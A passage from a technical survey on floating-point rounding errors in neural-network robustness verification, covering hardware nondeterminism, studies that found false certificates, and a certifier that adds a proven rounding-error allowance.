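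If the inputs could be any real numbers, rounded to float32 on arrival, this ratio would be unbounded. Float32 has finitely many numbers, so the ratio has a maximum over float32 inputs, but it is too large to be useful for certification. With L = 2²⁴ and the margin of 1.75 at the centre, the Lipschitz check certifies a radius of 1.75/2²⁴, about 1.04 × 10⁻⁷. The nearest other float32 inputs are 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ away, so the certified ball contains no float32 input except the centre.

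The steps also mean that checking only the ends of an interval, as a method that relies on linearity does, can miss the extremes. Over the real numbers, the score of A minus x is always 0. In float32 it is −0.75 at the left end of the ball and 0.25 at the right end, but it reaches −1 at x = 1 and almost 1 just after it, both in the interior.

The constant 2²⁴ makes the steps large enough to see. In an ordinary network, the steps are usually tiny compared with the margins, but every layer that rounds produces them.

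### A finite ball

The executed network accepts only finitely many inputs, so in principle a program could prove the property by testing every input in the ball. This is practical for the network with one input, because the ball from 0.75 to 1.75 contains 10,485,761 float32 numbers, which a laptop can test quickly. The result would be exact for a deterministic environment. With two such inputs, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

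Images have a coarser grid. Within an l-infinity distance of 8/255, each 8-bit value has up to 17 possible settings. A black value has nine, because it can only increase. Four values have at most 83,521 combinations and ten have at most about two trillion, so enumeration works when an attacker can alter only a handful of values, but not for a whole photograph.

The finite set of possible pixel values depends on how the program receives its input. Within 8/255 of a mid-grey pixel, an ordinary image file can represent only the 17 levels, while a float32 array passed directly to the network can represent more than 1.5 million values. Murray searches for counterexamples using both 8-bit images and unrestricted float32 vectors.

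Rounding also affects which images lie inside the ball. The float32 number closest to 8/255 is larger than 8/255 by about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. If a black pixel rises by eight levels, the program therefore loads a value just outside a ball of radius exactly 8/255, and a certificate at that radius does not strictly cover the image. A certificate at radius 0.0314 avoids the problem.

Apart from such details at the edge, the inputs cause no difficulty, because the real ball contains every representable vector within ε of the centre and a proof over the ball covers them all. In the one-input example, the proof is correct about the real-number network's label at 0.75, but the executed network applies a different function to that input.

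### How much real environments differ

*OPEN-1B* (2026), the documentation of an auditable training run, distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on one machine in one environment. It is reproducible if it returns the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Most machine-learning frameworks offer a "deterministic mode", which provides only determinism.

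Sums are the main obstacle to reproducibility. A processor may add the 784 products of a digit classifier's first layer one after another, whereas a graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum across thousands of lanes and combines the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the hardware. In float32, the four numbers 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ can add up to three different totals:

- ((2²⁴ + 1) + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
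- (2²⁴ + 1) + (1 − 2²⁴) = 1
- ((1 + 1) + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ = 2

Hardware can fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. In a toy format with three significant binary digits, 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625 rounds to 1.5, so subtracting 1.5 gives 0. The fused instruction subtracts 1.5 from the unrounded product and gives 0.0625.

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran the same trained image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 platforms, all using TensorFlow 2.5.0. For a single network and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different output vectors. This count excludes any differences between frameworks or releases.

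On the 64 platforms without a GPU, the number of different outputs ranged from 3 to 16, depending on the network. Each platform gave the same output every time. The outputs varied with the width of the processor's vector instructions, which determines how many numbers it adds at once. Using more cores reduced the number of different outputs. Nine processor types gave five with two cores and three with 16, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions.

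The 11 platforms with GPUs were less consistent. They gave 8 to 10 different outputs per network, and 39 of 99 results varied between runs on the same GPU. Schlögl and colleagues traced this to the choice of algorithm. GPU libraries contain many ways to compute a convolution, the main operation in image networks, and the software picks one by timing each candidate once, just before the first input. A brief delay elsewhere in the machine can change which one it picks. On one GPU, an NVIDIA P100, 33 runs of the same network on the same data used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

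TensorFlow has a setting that always uses the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. It does not guarantee the same results on two GPU models, because they may support different algorithms.

One of the networks produced three different outputs across a set of processors in float16, nine in float32 and four in float64. Float32 produced the most because coarser rounding hides many small discrepancies and finer rounding prevents many. Which processors agreed in float16 looked arbitrary, so lowering the precision is not a reliable way to make them agree.

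Changing the software on one chip can alter a network's outputs more than changing the chip. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small float32 classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three different processor designs. With the default settings of ONNX Runtime, all four returned identical bytes for all 1,000 test images. When the researchers kept one chip and switched only the execution provider, the component that supplies the arithmetic routines, all 1,000 outputs changed. On average the outputs agreed in about 15 of the 23 stored binary digits, and no label changed.

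In this network the two versions agreed in fewer than 3 digits on average after the first convolution, but in more than 15 by the output. ReLU and pooling layers discard information, including some of the discrepancy. A calculation that assumes errors only grow would have overestimated the final difference.

The same experiments show how hard it can be to know which environment a network runs in. In a preliminary test, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular execution provider, but the software used the default one without raising an error. They noticed only because they had recorded which provider each run used.

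The batch is also part of the environment, since an input's scores can depend on how many other inputs the program processes at the same time. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that deviations in GPU matrix products depend on the batch and follow a structured pattern, so treating them as independent random noise would be misleading. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a short question is enough to produce different scores on different systems, although the text of the answer usually doesn't reveal the difference.

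Most of these deviations are far smaller than the theoretical worst case. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) compared individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, on four GPU models. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case under IEEE 754. They also simulated a dishonest cloud provider who alters intermediate values to change the result. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on an 8-billion-parameter language model succeeded when the alterations only had to stay within the worst-case limits, but none succeeded when they had to stay within the range that GPUs produce when run honestly.

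### Labels that depend on the machine

In these measurements, the label rarely changes for ordinary inputs. A change becomes likely only where two scores nearly tie, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

Slides by Schlögl and colleagues show a clothing image that two Intel processors and one AMD processor all labelled "Shirt". The Intel machines reported a confidence of 0.98742348 and the AMD machine 0.98742346. For another image, found by a deliberate search, the Intel machines returned "Shirt" at 0.50000011 and the AMD machine returned "Coat" at 0.49999996. In both cases, the reported confidences differed by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷.

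The label a network assigns can also depend on which software library does the arithmetic. Frameworks such as PyTorch rely on interchangeable libraries, including Intel's MKL, Nvidia's CUDA and Apple's Accelerate. Konrad Rieck's team in Berlin constructed inputs whose label changes with the library, in a 2025 conference paper described in BIFOLD's *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*.

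Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, searched an l-infinity ball for such inputs, which brings the problem close to local robustness. They ran the same medical model on one GPU and on several, and allowed each pixel of an image to change by up to 0.03. The search lowered the single-GPU version's error on the true label and raised the multi-GPU version's error. It succeeded when only the single-GPU version was still correct. This happened on 21% to 43% of the test images for vision models, depending on the model and the software, and on 32% to 98% for models that answer questions about images. In their example, the single-GPU version correctly identifies an abdominal CT scan, and the two-GPU version labels the same image a chest X-ray.

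Besides adding numbers in a different order, the multi-GPU software may switch some layers to a lower precision or replace groups of operations with faster equivalents, which can change scores much more. Either way, a hospital that tested the model on one GPU and then deployed it on two would be using a different function, and a certificate that held for the first might not hold for the second. If a service alternates between the two arrangements, F_E(x′) contains two labels for an image x′ that they classify differently, and local robustness fails.

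### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two standards that verification papers had tended to merge. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network, while the verifier itself computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the floating-point output of the deployed network, in an environment that may vary from run to run. Outward rounding, exact fractions and checked proofs all aim at theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for the methods developers use to guarantee theoretical soundness, such as interval analysis and its variants.

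The verifier's final interval contains the program's output if the verifier performs the same operations as the program, in the same order and format, and rounds outwards. If two computed values lie in their intervals, their exact sum lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program's rounded sum lies between the lower sum rounded down and the upper sum rounded up. The same reasoning applies to every later operation.

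In the one-input example, adding 2²⁴ to the ball [0.75, 1.75] gives [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] after outward rounding in float32. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2], so the margin lies in [−0.25, 1.75]. Because this interval includes negative values, the verifier cannot certify the input, which is correct for the float32 program.

The guarantee still holds if the verifier uses a coarser format than the program. For example, every float32 bound is also a float64 number, so rounding a result to float64 cannot move it past the bound. The guarantee can fail if the verifier uses a more precise format. A verifier that computes intervals in float64 gets a margin of [0.5, 1.5] and certifies the input. That interval is correct for the real-number network, but it excludes the −0.25 that the float32 program returns.

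Changing the order of addition breaks the guarantee even when the format is the same. In another set of slides, Szász (2025) adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in float64 in each of the three possible orders. The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2.

| Order | Float64 result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

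Every interval contains the exact sum, so all three calculations are theoretically sound. But if the verifier uses the last order and the program uses either of the others, the program's result lies outside the verifier's interval. This can produce a wrong label. If the margin is computed by subtracting 2⁵³ from the sum and then subtracting 1, the verifier computes exactly 1 and the program computes −1.

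Methods that keep linear terms can fail even when they are given the order of operations and the number format. For the one-input network, such a method simplifies (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ to x and finds a smallest margin of 0.5. This simplification removes the operations where rounding occurs, so a verifier can do the algebra exactly and still issue a false certificate for the program.

### The worst order of addition

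If the order in which a machine adds is unknown, a practically sound verifier has to allow for every possible order. There are 1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2n − 3) ways to add n numbers in pairs. Three numbers can be added in 3 orders, as in the table, and ten in more than 34 million. For the 784 products in one unit of a digit classifier, the number of orders has over 2,000 digits.

The verifier would not have to try every order if it could directly find the one with the lowest or highest result. Szász and colleagues hypothesize that finding this order is NP-hard. They have not proved it, but they argue on broader grounds that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness. The difficulty arises even for a single input, and a verifier must handle a whole ball of them.

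A verifier can avoid searching over summation orders by using a rounding bound that holds for every order, if the extra pessimism is acceptable. Alternatively, the user can fix the order, though this may not be possible on a GPU that chooses its algorithms by timing them and using the fastest.

### Ten verifier configurations, ten failures

Szász and colleagues tested existing verifiers on networks whose behaviour depends on a feature of the execution environment, such as the precision of the numbers or the order of the additions. Each network looks robust in the environment that the verifier assumes, but the same weights give different labels in another environment. All ten verifier configurations they tried were vulnerable.

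Here the verifier's conclusion about the real-number network can be entirely correct, so more careful arithmetic in the verifier does not help. It would have exposed the trigger in the attack by Zombori and colleagues in the previous section, where the verifier lost a small term and reached a wrong conclusion about the real-number network.

The networks are artificial, but they still refute soundness, because soundness is a claim about every network and one false certificate disproves it. The tests do not show how often certificates for ordinary networks are false, although Murray has found false certificates for ordinarily trained networks at very small radii. As with the earlier attack, the immediate risk is a dishonest supplier, here one who knows or can guess that customers run the network in a different environment from the verifier's.

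Szász advises verifying the network together with its deployment environment. That would be feasible on the Raspberry Pi computers, since each one repeated its own results and the execution provider was the main thing to record. For the P100, the proof would have to cover every sequence of convolution algorithms the GPU might select, including any that did not appear in the 33 runs.

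## Executed networks that break real-number certificates

Szász and colleagues designed their networks to fail, and an ordinarily trained network may never fail that way. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard looked for false certificates on ordinary networks. Murray credits them with first showing that rounding in a network's execution can make certificates from complete verifiers false.

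### Images on the edge of robustness

Jia and Rinard adversarially trained two small convolutional networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, computed a provable robustness of 94.63% for the MNIST network at an l-infinity ε of 0.1 and 44.73% for the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

For most certified images, the smallest margin in the ball is far larger than any rounding error. Jia and Rinard therefore dimmed each image until the network was only just robust. The smallest margin changes continuously with brightness, so if it is positive for the original image and negative for a dimmer one, it takes every small positive value at brightness levels in between. In the example network at ε = 0.4, the smallest margin around the centre (1, x₂) is 2x₂ + 0.2. This is 0.2 at x₂ = 0 and 0.0000002 at x₂ = −0.0999999, where the real-number network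 is still robust.

The search had three steps:

1. Find a brightness at which MIPVerify reports the image as robust, although it no longer does so at a brightness lower by less than 10⁻⁷.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the ball with the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that input, keep those that lower the margin of the executed network, and never leave the ball.

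The last step works because, over such short distances, rounding errors affect the scores more than the change in the input does. When Jia and Rinard moved a single pixel by up to 10⁻⁶, the scores changed irregularly, although no ReLU input changed sign and the real-number network was therefore linear there. They checked the distance between the two images in both float32 and float64, so a mismeasured distance is unlikely to explain the results.

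They ran the search on 32 certified images from each data set, against five ways in which PyTorch can compute a convolution:

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default convolution | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN (Nvidia's library), matrix-based | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

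In total, there were 82 false certificates in 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which failed in half of its 64 cases, uses fewer multiplications because it adds and subtracts groups of pixels before multiplying, then reverses this step afterwards. It is faster than the other methods but rounds less accurately. A GPU library that times several algorithms and keeps the fastest may choose it without the user knowing.

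The 82 successes measure how often the search got close enough to the edge, and they are weak evidence of how common false certificates are. MIPVerify became extremely slow near the edge, and some searches ran out of time while the smallest margin was still large. All 35 cases with an executed margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ after the second step ended in a false certificate, and in 18 of them the executed network already gave the wrong label before any random changes.

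The experiment does not completely separate rounding in the verifier from rounding in the executed network. MIPVerify's solver computes in float64, and Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in its answers, so some of the certificates may also be false for the real-number network. The differences between the five implementations come from execution, because all started from the same images and verifier output.

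### Why a looser verifier escaped

Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, the incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the dimmed versions, whereas MIPVerify had certified all 64.

CROWN's lower bound on a margin is usually below the true minimum. If the true minimum is 10⁻⁷, almost any looseness pushes the bound below zero, and CROWN issues no certificate. Interval bounds are also too loose to certify the example network at the centre (1, −0.0999999) with ε = 0.4, where they give a lower bound of about −0.8 on the margin.

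This protection disappears when the bounds are no longer loose. If every ReLU input keeps its sign throughout the ball, linear bounds are exact, and CROWN is as exposed as a complete verifier. Jia and Rinard built a small network like this, in which one class leads by a constant 10⁻⁷ over the real numbers. CROWN certified it, and they found counterexamples for all five implementations. They note that a final layer could multiply the scores by a large factor and limit them to the range from −2 to 2, so that they would look normal to a user.

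### Rounding in the execution alone

Murray tested the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions. It has no rounding error of its own, so any false certificate it issues must come from the network's execution. The certifier uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, which usually overestimates how fast a margin can fall. This looseness might have offset the rounding error in the network, as it did for CROWN.

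A loose Lipschitz bound may not protect a certificate from rounding error when ε is small, because the looseness shrinks with ε and the rounding error does not. Suppose that a margin falls by at most 1 per unit of distance and the certifier uses L = 2. At ε = 0.3 the certifier's bound on the fall is too large by 0.3, far more than float32 rounding could cause in an ordinary network. At ε = 10⁻⁷ the bound is too large by only 10⁻⁷, which is less than the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers just above 1.

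Murray's first search started from a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and then repeatedly halved the line between the two points. It ended with a certified point on one side and a differently labelled point on the other, and then moved them apart as far as the certificate still allowed. Murray checked every pair again in exact arithmetic. The search stopped after 30 counterexamples for each of the three models (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) in each number format. The radii follow the precision of the format:

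| Format of the execution | Radii of the false certificates (l2) |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The models' standard values of ε are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least 70,000 times larger than the float32 radii. Murray therefore ran a second search under conditions that a user would care about, with unaltered test images as centres, the standard ε, and counterexamples restricted to ordinary 8-bit pixel values. An attack with 200 steps and five restarts searched the ball around each of the roughly 22,500 certified test images and found no counterexample for any of the three models.

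Murray explains this result with a condition that every such counterexample must meet. The combined rounding errors in the margins at the two images must exceed the amount by which the centre passed the check plus the amount by which the check overestimates the fall in the margin. In ordinarily trained float32 models, the rounding errors are tiny and most images pass the check comfortably.

A supplier who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a large constant to the units of each model's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as the one-input network in the previous section does with 2²⁴. Over the real numbers, this change has almost no effect, and the Lipschitz constants that the certifier uses stay the same because they do not depend on added constants. In float32, the change makes the rounding errors in the scores about a million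 times larger.

The altered MNIST model's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The same search now refuted 24 of these certificates (0.25%), as well as 204 for Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true number of invalid certificates may be higher.

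### One input, two labels

An executed network can also give different answers for the same input. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied sums in which each GPU thread adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on the order in which the threads finish.

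The first test used a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and points exactly on its decision boundary, where the score should be zero. The computed float64 score varied by about ±3 × 10⁻⁹ over the simulated orders and by about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹ over 1,000 real runs on one GPU. Both variations are thousands of times larger than float64 rounding can cause with inputs of ordinary size, so the inputs were probably very large. No simulated order changed the label of points at least about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary.

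Another program running on the same GPU can change the order of additions. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications as a background load and used an optimiser to choose the matrix size. They could then push points near the decision boundary to the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. When they summed lists of a million numbers on several GPUs, background work and dividing one GPU among several users both changed the order of the additions, but limiting the GPU's power had no noticeable effect. Customers who share a GPU in a cloud service could therefore disturb each other's results by accident.

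They repeated the experiment with graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a set of papers linked by citations. These models add up information from each node's neighbours in no fixed order. The figures below are for a ten-layer model in float32, averaged over 100 training runs, and give the number of correct labels out of 500:

| Inputs | Fixed order | 10,000 ordinary runs | Chosen background load | Worst order found |
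|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Targeted attack, strength 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

In the third column, an input counts as wrong if any of the 10,000 runs mislabels it, and accuracy still does not fall. Ordinary variation between runs therefore did not lower accuracy on average. Accuracy dropped only when someone chose the load or the order to cause errors. Shanmugavelu and colleagues report that the largest drop was 4.6%. The averages they list for that case, 316 and 303, differ by 2.6 percentage points.

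This work did not test a verifier. But if a GPU can return two labels for the same input, any robustness certificate for that input is false on that GPU, even at ε = 0.

### How much does this matter?

The searches differ in what they hold fixed, and false certificates become harder to find as the conditions become more realistic:

| Study | Centre | ε | Weights | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
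| Jia and Rinard | Dimmed test image | Standard | Ordinary | 82 of 320 cases |
| Jin and colleagues | Test image | Fitted to each image | Ordinary | 15.83% of attacks |
| Murray, first search | Point near the boundary | About 10⁻⁶ or less | Ordinary | 30 per model, then stopped |
| Murray, second search | Test image | Standard | Ordinary | None |
| Murray, second search | Test image | Standard | Altered | 24, 204 and 370 |

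Jin and colleagues criticise Jia and Rinard for violating only certificates of synthetic images. Jin and colleagues' own counterexamples use unaltered test images, but at a radius fitted to each image. Each study therefore relaxes one realistic condition. Among searches on networks with ordinary weights, the only one that used unaltered test images and a radius not fitted to each image found no counterexamples.

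There is also an argument that the effect must be small for a network that was not designed to break certificates. If a certificate is correct for the real-number network and false for the executed one, the two networks give different labels at the counterexample, so the real scores there are within rounding error of a tie. A test image is therefore at risk only if its smallest margin in the ball is about 10⁻⁶ or less. If the smallest margins of 10,000 test images were spread evenly over a range of just one unit, the chance that any of them fell that close to zero would be about 1%.

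Competition results support the same conclusion. In 2025 no tool's counterexample contradicted any of the 1,493 proofs by α,β-CROWN, even when Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in accepting violations. But the entrants were not looking for rounding errors. The competition's organisers wrote in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) that big soundness bugs were rare but that few or none of the tools were sound for floating point, especially those that compute in float32 for speed.

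The opposing argument is that a user of Tobler and colleagues' certifier cannot tell from its output which models have false certificates. It gave almost identical results for the original and altered MNIST models, whose accuracies differed by 0.07 percentage points, but only one of them has false certificates at ε = 0.3. Murray accepts that the certifier is sound in practice for the three ordinary models, but attributes this to their small rounding errors, which the certifier never examines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* similarly argues that real-number verification hides numerical faults until an adversary who understands them exploits them. In its example, the fault is present even without an adversary, because the SoftSign activation never decreases over the real numbers but its float32 version sometimes does.

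Lower precision can also bring networks that weren't built to break certificates closer to failing at the radii used in practice. In Murray's first search, the largest radius in float16 is about a sixteenth of the standard ε for CIFAR-10, whereas in float32 it is at least 70,000 times smaller than that ε.

The evidence supports the first side for a float32 network that its user trained in the ordinary way, with 8-bit images and a standard ε. But that evidence consists of failed attacks, and people ask for certificates because failed attacks have been poor evidence in the past. Users who trained the network themselves have good reason to think its rounding errors are small, but users who received it from a stranger do not, and the certificate does not give them one.

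### Certifying a slightly larger ball

A user might try to repair this by certifying a slightly larger ball than the one they claim, for example by proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999.

This repair works in the example network. The margin 2x₂ + 1 falls steadily towards the edge of the ball, so reducing the radius by 10⁻⁵ leaves a margin of at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, well above the float32 rounding error in such a small calculation. The repair would probably have removed many of Jia and Rinard's counterexamples for the same reason.

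Proving real-number robustness at a larger ε does not always justify a floating-point claim at a smaller one. The one-input network of the previous section has a robustness radius of 1 over the real numbers and 0.25 in float32, so even a real-number proof at 0.99 does not justify a float32 claim at 0.5. Enlarging the ball also fails for the network in which one class leads by a constant 10⁻⁷, because the real-number network is robust at every ε.

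Certifying a larger ε does not in general protect against rounding errors in the scores, because a margin can be positive throughout a large ball and still be tiny near the centre. The Lipschitz check is an exception. If the margin at x exceeds L·ε′ for some ε′ larger than ε, it stays above L(ε′ − ε) everywhere in the smaller ball. With L = 2, ε′ = 0.31 and ε = 0.3, the margin stays above 0.02, which is ample for an ordinary float32 network but may not be for one whose rounding errors are a million times larger.

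A second version of the repair requires every margin to stay above a threshold instead of above zero. This applies the allowance to the scores, where rounding errors occur, but the threshold can't be interpreted without knowing how large the scores and their errors are. Jia and Rinard object to both versions that an adversary may be able to scale the scores at will. They add that the gap between a verifier's claimed bound and the true one can be much larger than a small allowance, and cite a report that MIPVerify returned NaN for networks with some weights removed.

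The competition's tolerance for counterexamples has a similar limit. Ladner and colleagues concede that even with fixed software and a fixed tolerance, the verdict on a borderline counterexample depends on the implementation that computes the scores.

Jia and Rinard conclude that a correct repair needs a tight bound that is sound for both the verifier and the program that runs the network, and they call this extremely challenging. A threshold can be part of such a repair if it comes from a proven limit on the particular network's rounding error that holds at every input in the ball.

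## Adding a rounding allowance to the proof

Murray proves a bound on the rounding error of fully connected ReLU networks that holds at every input in the ball, and builds a certifier on it. The certifier keeps the proof about the real-number network and reduces the margin by the most that rounding could take away. The difficulty is that the certifier runs the network only at the centre, while the bound has to hold everywhere in the ball.

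### The error of one dot product

The proof starts from the error bound for a single operation, with an extra term η for products very close to zero:

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, where |δ| ≤ u.

In float32, |η| is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Murray's certifier includes this term in every formula, but the formulas here omit it because it is too small to affect any figure below.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a network consists of dot products, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. The program rounds each product when it multiplies, and again at every addition that the product passes through. There are only n − 1 additions, so no product goes through more than n roundings. Each rounding multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, which gives

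fl(w·z) = w₁z₁(1 + θ₁) + … + wₙzₙ(1 + θₙ), where |θᵢ| ≤ γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

The program therefore returns the exact dot product for weights that each differ from the network's weights by a relative error of at most γₙ. γₙ is close to n·u when n·u is small. For the 784 inputs of a digit classifier, γₙ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in float32 and 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ in float64, but 0.47 in float16.

The total error is at most γₙ(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|). The absolute values matter when large products cancel, because the error scales with the size of the products, not with their small sum. This is why the constant 2²⁴ caused such a large error in the one-input network.

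### Why the order of addition does not matter

The argument uses the number of roundings but not their order, so the bound holds for every order. Intervals computed using one order can miss the result of another, as they did for the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1. The error bound for the two additions in that sum is γ₂(2⁵³ + 2), slightly more than 2, so the range around the exact sum contains both possible results, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2.

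Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers does not fix the interval method, because adding them in decreasing order, or in decreasing order of absolute value, does not always give the smallest result. Their hardest test network contains a unit that adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, which gives 512. A program that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away each 1 it adds and gets 0, which makes the network give the wrong labels. All ten verifier configurations missed this.

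The error bound would have caught it. The sum has 513 additions and its terms have a total absolute value of about 2⁵⁴, so the bound is about 1,026. A range of 1,026 on either side of 512 includes 0. Murray did not run these networks, which contain convolutions that the certifier does not support, but the same calculation would apply to this unit. This calculation does not require a search for the worst order of additions, but it gives a wider range than necessary.

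This answers their objection for programs that compute each output as a plain sum of rounded products. The factor γₙ does not cover Winograd convolution, which combines inputs before it multiplies. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. The version of the proof checked in the theorem prover Rocq adds the terms in order from one end of the list to the other. For other orders, the guarantee relies on a textbook result.

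### From one layer to the next

Two bounds describe what happens at each layer. The number r_ℓ limits the l2 length of the vector that layer ℓ produces in the real-number network. The number D_ℓ limits the distance between that vector and the one the program computes. Both have to hold for every input in the ball. For a ReLU network,

r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖·r_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖,

D₀ = 0, D_ℓ = (‖W_ℓ‖ + κ‖|W_ℓ|‖)·D_{ℓ−1} + κ‖|W_ℓ|‖·r_{ℓ−1} + u‖b_ℓ‖.

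Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W, and |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The factor κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ) accounts for rounding in both the dot product and the bias addition.

D₀ is zero because the program receives its input exactly. Each layer multiplies the accumulated deviation by at most its spectral norm plus a small correction for rounding. It also adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles, which is why r appears in the formula. ReLU introduces no rounding and cannot increase the distance between two vectors.

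### Numbers that are too large or too small

The error model fails once a result overflows, so the certifier has to rule out overflow at every input in the ball. The vector that enters layer ℓ of the program has length at most r_{ℓ−1} + D_{ℓ−1}. Multiplying this by the length of the longest row of W_ℓ gives a number S, which is at least as large as the sum of the absolute products in any of the layer's dot products. No result in the layer can overflow if

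S(1 + γₙ) + the largest absolute bias < the largest number in the format.

From the first layer to the last, the certifier alternates between checking a layer and bounding its deviation. Each check uses the deviation bound from the previous layer, which is valid because that layer has already passed its own check. In float16, a layer with inputs of length up to 1,000 and a row of length 100 fails the check because their product, 100,000, exceeds the float16 maximum of 65,504, even if the terms would cancel to a small sum. In float32, all the models that Murray tested pass easily.

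Some software replaces subnormal results with zero. TensorFlow does this in float32 and offers no supported way to turn it off. Murray handles this by raising the limit on η to the smallest normal number, 2⁻¹²⁶ in float32, and applying that limit to additions too. A certificate with these larger constants holds whether or not the software keeps subnormals. The larger constants make almost no difference to the result. The Rocq proof does not yet cover this case.

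### The condition for a certificate

Only the margin matters at the last layer. Let w_c and w_j be the rows of the last weight matrix for the predicted class c and a competitor j, with biases b_c and b_j. The executed margin and the real margin differ by at most

E = (‖w_c − w_j‖ + κ‖|w_c| + |w_j|‖)·D + κ‖|w_c| + |w_j|‖·r + u(|b_c| + |b_j|),

where D and r are the bounds for the last hidden layer. The rounding terms contain |w_c| + |w_j|, not the smaller difference, because the program rounds the two scores separately and their errors need not cancel.

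The certifier computes E twice. E_ball uses r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and covers every input in the ball. E_centre uses r₀ = ‖x‖ and covers only x. Write m for the real margin, m̂ for the executed margin and L for the margin's Lipschitz constant in the real-number network. The certifier issues a certificate if, for every competing class,

m̂(x) − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

The proof is a chain of three inequalities. For any x′ in the ball that the program can receive,

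m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

≥ m(x) − L·ε − E_ball

≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − L·ε − E_ball.

The middle step is the Lipschitz check, which is valid only over the real numbers. The proof therefore needs a rounding allowance at x′, where it moves from the executed network to the real-number network, and another at x, where it moves back. If the last expression is positive, so is the executed margin at x′.

An input that passes this condition also passes the ordinary Lipschitz check, so the certificate also holds for the real-number network. The method therefore cannot certify a program that is robust only because of rounding, such as the variant of the one-input network in which the score of B is 1.5.

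### The condition on two small networks

The two-input network from earlier sections is small enough to do by hand. At the centre (1, 0), the margin is 1, L is 2 and the true radius is 0.5. The first weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so ‖W₁‖ is √2 and ‖|W₁|‖ is 2. With n = 2, κ is about 3u. For ε close to 0.5 the calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | At the centre | Over the ball |
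|---|---|---|
| Input length r₀ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Deviation after the first layer, D₁ = 6u·r₀ | 6u | 9u |
| Effect of D₁ on the margin, √2·D₁ | 8.5u | 12.7u |
| New rounding in the last layer, 6u·r₀ + u | 7u | 10u |
| E | 15.5u | 22.7u |

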